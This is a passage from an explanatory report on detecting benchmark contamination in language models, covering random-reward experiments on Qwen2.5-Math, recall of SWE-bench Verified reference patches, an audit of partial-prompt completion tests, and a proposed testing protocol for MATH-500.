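where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 100 and the model gives 100.5, the reward is 1 − 0.25 − 0.0025, or about 0.75.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, keeping another 300 of each for validation. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable gain. With inverted rewards, performance collapsed.

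Wu and colleagues also propose a mechanism. The training algorithm stops rewarding changes that move a token's probability more than about 20% above or below its starting value. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, so random pushes in both directions roughly cancel out. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is impossible, so only the lower limit applies and random rewards tend to make likely tokens more likely. In a sample of MATH-500 problems, the numbers in Qwen's answers already had high probabilities, while the probabilities of numbers in its answers to the ten-step calculations were more spread out.

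The evidence does not quite rule out strong mathematical ability as the explanation, although the researchers say it does. A model can assign high probability to an answer because it has memorised it or because the problem is easy for it, and the proposed mechanism would work in both cases. RandomCalculation also differs from MATH-500 in ways unrelated to contamination, as it consists of long calculations instead of worded problems and uses a different reward. Newly written competition problems of similar difficulty would make a better comparison. The RandomCalculation results do show that random rewards do not improve Qwen's mathematical performance in general, and the completion results are good evidence of contamination whatever explains the gains from random rewards.

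### Recall of reference fixes in SWE-bench Verified

Contamination also affects programming benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check the model's changes. The original human fix, called the reference or gold patch, is public.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty tasks from an earlier benchmark. In February 2026, the company stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the benchmark was contaminated, and many of its tests were still faulty. Reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, such as tests that required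 a function name the task never mentioned.

The two problems are connected, because a model that has memorised the original fix can pass a test that would otherwise be almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. The test for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included this parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it.

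OpenAI then tested three models for recall: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Cutting a task at a fixed point would have been too rigid, so it used another model to look for prompts that worked:

1. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, reference patch and tests.
2. Over 15 turns, it questioned the model under test, changing its prompts in response to earlier replies. It could also supply the opening words of a reply.
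3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained.
4. Where the evidence seemed strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away.
5. OpenAI reviewed the strong examples it published by hand.

All three models reproduced details of reference patches or task descriptions, though the published examples differ in strength. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the four lines that one patch removed and quoted the comment above them word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the correct change to a username rule, including the line numbers. Neither model could have deduced these details from its prompt.

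The GPT-5.2 example is less convincing. The prompt said the software should not query its database when the username is missing, and the model proposed returning early if the username or the password was missing. OpenAI describes this as the exact patch. The new lines match those in the real fix, but the model put them earlier in the function, and a competent programmer might have written them from the prompt.

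This procedure is better at finding recall than at measuring it. In its statement, OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model recalled, or how often the judges would have found "strong" evidence for tasks the models had never seen. As a partial comparison, the same procedure found rarer and milder cases in a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and no model produced a complete patch. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

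In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each task description piece by piece and had experts judge whether a model's replies contained details it had not yet been given. They found evidence of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks for every model tested. This count includes replies that only named the right file or function, which a model familiar with the project might guess. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), an earlier study found that models named the correct file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks, but also up to 53% for tasks from outside the benchmark. By a stricter count, every model in the 2026 leakage study recalled parts of the patch or the tests for more than 18% of the tasks.

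Chen and colleagues also measured how much the models gained from familiarity with the code. They reworded the task descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Success rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. On tasks created after the models' release, the same changes made the models take more steps but did not lower their success rates. Part of the models' success on SWE-bench Verified therefore depended on recognising the original code, since added difficulty alone would have lowered success rates on the newer tasks too.

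Another way to estimate the effect is to remove suspect tasks and recalculate the scores. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that this lowered the ten best results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11.8%. Scores fell by more than 20% on tasks that would take a person one to four hours, and by less than 10% on shorter ones. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe a similar correction, in which the company screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and left the flagged tasks out of the headline scores.

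## False positives and false negatives in contamination tests

A partial-prompt test can flag a problem that a model has never seen if the rest of the problem is easy to guess. It can also miss a problem that was in the training data if the model learned from it but can't recite it. In November 2026, Anand looked for both errors in an audit of the test that Wu and colleagues had applied to Qwen2.5.

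The audit covers seven models with downloadable weights and at most about 7 billion parameters: two Qwen2.5 assistants, two Qwen3 models, Olmo 3 7B and two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models. DeepSeek made the distilled models by training Qwen2.5-Math models on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1. Anand ran the test on MATH-500 with the same three prefix lengths (40%, 60% and 80%). He scored each continuation by exact match and by a looser rule that flags any ROUGE-L score of at least 0.75.

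The controls were the 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME competitions. The 2026 problems are the better controls because they are newer than all seven models. The 2025 problems are newer than only four of the models, and similar versions of several of these problems were online before the contest.

### Why short remainders cause false alarms

The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems that the ROUGE-L rule flagged at a 60% prefix, for four of the models.

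| Words left | Problems | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 178 | 31.5 | 15.7 | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| 9 to 14 | 162 | 22.8 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| 15 to 24 | 105 | 16.2 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 25 or more | 55 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guessing probably explains many of the flags on short remainders. The decline does not prove that these flags are false, since a model that has memorised a problem will also recite a short ending more easily than a long one. But a model could often guess a short ending, as in this invented 17-word problem: "A right triangle has legs of length 6 and 8. What is the length of its hypotenuse?" A 60% prefix ends after the first sentence, and a model could easily write the second without having seen it before.

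In MATH-500, a 60% prefix leaves eight words or fewer in 36% of the problems, and an 80% prefix leaves that few in 73%. For every model, between about half and three-quarters of the flags at 60% came from problems with eight words or fewer left. Minerva Math problems are longer, with a median of 22 words left, compared with 11 in MATH-500, and the test flagged at most 3.3% of them.

Anand expected stock phrases to explain many of the flags. "Express your answer as a common fraction", for example, occurs 6,519 times in the training data of OLMo 2. To test this, he compared each continuation with the endings of other problems of similar length. If it matched them about as well as it matched the ending of its own problem, that suggested shared style. Shared style accounted for only 21% of the 384 flags, less than the 30% he had predicted before running the experiment. Most of the flags on short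 remainders seem to arise because the start of a particular problem determines its ending, as with the triangle.

### Error rates on the controls

AIME problems typically end with a short request such as "Find m+n". Suppose a 55-word problem defines a probability m/n and ends "where m and n are relatively prime positive integers. Find m+n." An 80% prefix leaves only the last 11 words, which a model can predict from having seen other AIME problems. A 60% prefix leaves 22 words, so the model would also have to predict part of the question itself.

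The error rates follow this pattern. The table pools all seven models.

| Prefix | Exact match, both years | Exact match, 2026 only | ROUGE-L of at least 0.75, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 6.2% | 13.1% |

Exact match also flagged nothing with a 40% prefix. The rates for individual models can be higher than the pooled rates. For example, with a 60% prefix, the ROUGE-L rule flagged four of the 60 controls (6.7%) for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

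Exact match produced no false positives, but its true false-positive rate is less certain than Anand's upper limit of 0.9% implies. That limit treats the results as 420 independent trials, but they come from the same 60 problems tested on seven models. For any one model, no false positives in 60 problems is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. AIME problems also tend to be longer than MATH-500 problems, so their endings are harder to guess from a 60% prefix.

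The exact-match rates of the five models outside the Qwen2.5 assistant family may better indicate how often models complete MATH-500 problems correctly by guessing. At a 60% prefix, these rates were between 1.2% and 3.0%. Even if every one of those matches was a guess, guessing would explain very little of the 54.6% that Wu and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The audit therefore supports their main result, as Anand says, and casts doubt only on flags from 80% prefixes and from ROUGE-L thresholds.

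*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports further support from a repetition of the test, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 41.2% of MATH-500 exactly from a 60% prefix and none of AIME 2025. The MATH-500 figure is lower than the earlier 54.6%, possibly because of details such as where each team cut the text. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the same model completed only 0.69% from a 60% prefix but 12.47% from an 80% prefix. This increase would be expected if the endings were easy to guess.

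### Calibration against other model families

If an ending is easy to guess, models from other developers should often guess it too. Anand used this to separate recall from guessing. He sorted the models into four families (Qwen2.5 assistants, R1-Distill, Qwen3 and Olmo 3) and called a flag *specific* to a model if it met two conditions:

- the model's own ROUGE-L score was at least 0.75;
- the median score of the models from other families on the same problem was below 0.5.

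The hypotenuse question would fail the second condition because most models would complete it, while a long and unusual ending that only one model family could reproduce would pass. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems flagged before and after this calibration.

| Model | All flags: 40% prefix | 60% | 80% | Specific flags: 40% prefix | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.0 | 22.6 | 35.8 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 12.0 |
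| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 7.4 | 14.6 | 24.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.8 | 9.8 | 19.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6 | 9.4 | 21.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2.4 | 8.0 | 18.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the total number of flags nearly tripled as the prefix grew from 40% to 80%, but the number of specific flags hardly changed. A shorter remainder is easier to guess, so a signal that stays almost constant as the prefix grows is probably recall. At a 60% prefix, about 11% of MATH-500 remains as a Qwen2.5 signal, while most of the flags on other models disappear.

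Olmo 3's flags look like guesses for another reason. Because no index of Olmo 3's training data exists, Anand searched OLMo 2's for a 15-word passage from the middle of each sufficiently long problem. The ROUGE-L rule flagged Olmo 3 on one of the 28 problems whose passage appeared in a large web collection within that data, and on 16 of the 163 whose passage did not appear in the data at all. If the flags reflected recall, one would expect a higher rate among the problems found in the collection.

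Calibration can miss contamination when several model families have trained on the same benchmark. If they can all recite a problem, the rule discards it as easy to guess. This may have happened here, since Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3 base models could also complete many MATH-500 problems. The 11.4% is therefore better read as recall specific to Qwen2.5 than as total contamination.

The audit covers only mathematics and has few controls, so its error rates may not apply to programming tasks or exam questions. It also includes no base models, although the strongest results for Qwen2.5 came from them.

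### Contamination that distillation hides

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is the clearest possible false negative in the audit. Further training of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, removed nearly all the verbatim recall, and the distilled model completed only 2.6% of MATH-500 exactly from a 60% prefix. It may still benefit from what the base model learned from the benchmark, but Anand did not measure this and says the result is consistent with a false negative without proving one. Ordinary assistant training also greatly reduced exact completions in Qwen3, so the loss of recall is not limited to distillation.

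Distillation could also pass on an advantage to a model that never saw the benchmark. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, fine-tuned a teacher model on a benchmark, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. As a control, they repeated this with a teacher that had not trained on the benchmark.

The students did better with the benchmark-trained teacher. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that this teacher had trained on, a student with 0.6 billion parameters improved from 26.3% to 31.3%. It did not improve with the clean teacher. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it scored 57.3% with the benchmark-trained teacher and 49.2% with the clean one.

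Neither result quite shows that contamination spreads this way. The GPQA gain is ten questions out of 198, which could easily be chance. The ARC gain is more reliable, but that teacher had trained only on the benchmark's training questions, so the student may have acquired a legitimate skill. If contamination does spread through a teacher's output, a completion test on the student will probably miss it, because the student was not trained on the questions' original wording.

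### Detection after reinforcement learning

Tests that do not depend on recitation can also fail. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned models on half the questions of several benchmarks and applied ten detection methods. Several methods initially distinguished those questions from the other half. They were much less accurate after the models were trained further with reinforcement learning, even when that training used no benchmark questions.

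Scores remained inflated after reinforcement learning. The contaminated version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 45.6% over six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a clean model that also had reinforcement learning. This gap of about 5 percentage points was down from 8.8 before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.1 points, but they compared the contaminated model with a clean one that had no reinforcement learning. A developer relying on the detectors could have concluded that there had never been any contamination.

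In another experiment, the researchers contaminated models that were already good at reasoning, and most detection methods did little better than chance. The models had become more confident on unseen questions from the same benchmarks as well as on the ones they had trained on, so high confidence did little to distinguish seen questions from unseen ones.

### Contamination that fades and returns

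Training on enough new text can make a model lose the advantage it gained from a leaked benchmark. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks up to 144 times into the training data of small models and held out other questions for comparison. They measured training length in units of 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the best model from a fixed amount of computation. For their 124-million-parameter model, one unit is about 2.5 billion tokens.

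The researchers inserted the questions during the second unit of training. One unit later, the model still did better on them than on held-back questions. After five units of new text, this advantage had disappeared, even for questions with 144 copies. When the researchers instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained, so new text seems to be important for forgetting.

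Bordt and colleagues found similar fading in a larger model. They added four copies of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo 7B, which raised its accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points. Many current models train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so a few copies of a benchmark early in training may have little effect on their scores.

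These experiments stopped before the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into a product. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, added those stages:

1. They took base models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, and trained each on another 25 billion tokens.
2. In one version of each model, the first 2 billion tokens contained five copies of the test items of GSM8K and MBPP, a set of short Python tasks.
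3. They then gave both versions the same clean post-training, either supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions or reinforcement learning.

The contaminated models scored higher than the uncontaminated ones right after training on the test items, but the gap had almost closed by the end of the 25 billion tokens. After post-training, it widened again to between 2 and 4 percentage points in nearly every case. The advantage was limited to the leaked benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning it partly extended to similar benchmarks that had not leaked, so some of it was real improvement.

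The individual gaps are close to the smallest the test sets can detect. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so at 50% accuracy the 95% margin of error on a difference between two models is nearly 4 points by the method Kocyigit and Yildirim use. Gaps in the same direction across several models are better evidence than any single gap. If that pattern is real, testing a base model's scores can miss an advantage that appears only in the finished model.

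### Why recall and score inflation are different quantities

The ability to recite problems and higher scores on them may each occur in a model without the other.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems and their solutions. The models then wrote out solutions by greedy decoding. With up to 10 copies, their scores stayed close to those of models trained without the test problems, but at about 100 copies they rose sharply. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved almost none of them, so the gain came from memorised solutions.

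The probabilities changed much earlier than the scores. After training on a single copy of the test text, almost every model predicted it better than the researchers estimated any clean model could with any amount of training compute. That estimate extrapolates from very small models, but the result shows that training can leave a clear trace of a benchmark without raising the score. A test based on probabilities would correctly detect contamination in such a model, but a reader would be wrong to infer that its score was inflated.

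The number of copies at which scores rise will not be the same for large models. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies make up 2% of the 344-million-parameter model's training data but would make up less than 0.001% of a training set of 15 trillion tokens.

The type of question matters too. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, four copies of multiple-choice questions raised the accuracy of a 774-million-parameter model from 49% to 65%. A model can answer such a question just by giving the right option a higher probability than the others, whereas to benefit from a memorised solution to a MATH problem it has to reproduce a long text without error. A multiple-choice score can therefore rise well before the model can recite anything.

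*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) evaluates a contamination test that looks only at a model's output. The test generates 50 random answers to a question and counts how many are nearly identical to the greedy answer, on the theory that a model will keep repeating an answer it has memorised. Sela fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on GSM8K problems, with ten copies of each leaked item, but trained only 0.2% as many parameters as the model contains. The test was right 51% of the time, where chance is 50%, while a simple check of the probability of each question was right 78% of the time. When training could change all the parameters, the output test was right 96% of the time.

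How the tester generates the answers also affects how much memorisation helps. Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40 when they sampled from the model's unadjusted probabilities instead of decoding greedily. The drop was largest for long solutions, because every extra token is another chance for an error. A greedy completion test can therefore find recall that adds little to a score measured by random sampling.

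Even when scores are inflated, the ranking of models may be roughly right. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares the results of 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. Contamination mostly raised scores by similar amounts, and the order seldom changed. Inflated scores may therefore still help someone choose between models, but they overstate how many new problems a model can solve.

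### A protocol for one benchmark

Anand recommends a minimum remainder, a prefix of at most 60%, exact match, later controls and a comparison with other families. Here is how a tester could apply these to MATH-500, with invented results for a new model:

1. **Set a minimum remainder.** Cut each problem at 60% of its words and keep those with at least 15 words left. By Anand's counts, 160 of the 500 problems qualify. Cutting at 40% would keep more, because a problem then needs only 25 words instead of about 38, but the model would have less text to prompt its recall. Report the shorter problems separately.
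2. **Run the base model if it is available.** Give it the plain text without chat formatting and decode greedily. Test the finished assistant as well, since that is the version people will use.
3. **Count exact matches.** Ignore differences in spacing and similar formatting. Suppose the model completes 24 of the 160 problems, or 15%.
4. **Test later problems.** Collect problems in the same style that appeared after the model's release, with remainders of similar length. If the model completes none of 300, the false-positive rate is probably below 1%. A single AIME paper has only 15 problems, so this means combining many contests. (With enough controls, the tester could instead use a score and set its threshold by the conformal test.)
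5. **Test other families.** Run the same 160 problems on models from at least three other developers. If any of them completes four of the 24, set those four aside as possibly guessable. The remaining 20 are 12.5% of the sample, with a 95% range of about 8% to 19%.
6. **Measure the score separately.** The 12.5% is a rate of recall. To estimate how much the benchmark score is inflated, compare the model's accuracy on MATH-500 with its accuracy on new problems of similar difficulty.

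If the model had completed none of the 160 problems, the tester could say that its rate of exact recall on problems of this length, under this procedure, is probably below 2%. The model might still have trained on the benchmark without retaining the wording, or learned from a teacher model that had trained on it. The tester could accurately report: "Given 60% of each problem, the model completed none of the 160 exactly. We found no evidence of verbatim recall, but this test cannot rule out that the benchmark was in the training data of this model or its predecessors, or that the model's score is inflated." To call the model "uncontaminated", the developer would need to search the training data, including the data used to train any base model or teacher, and even that search can miss reworded copies.
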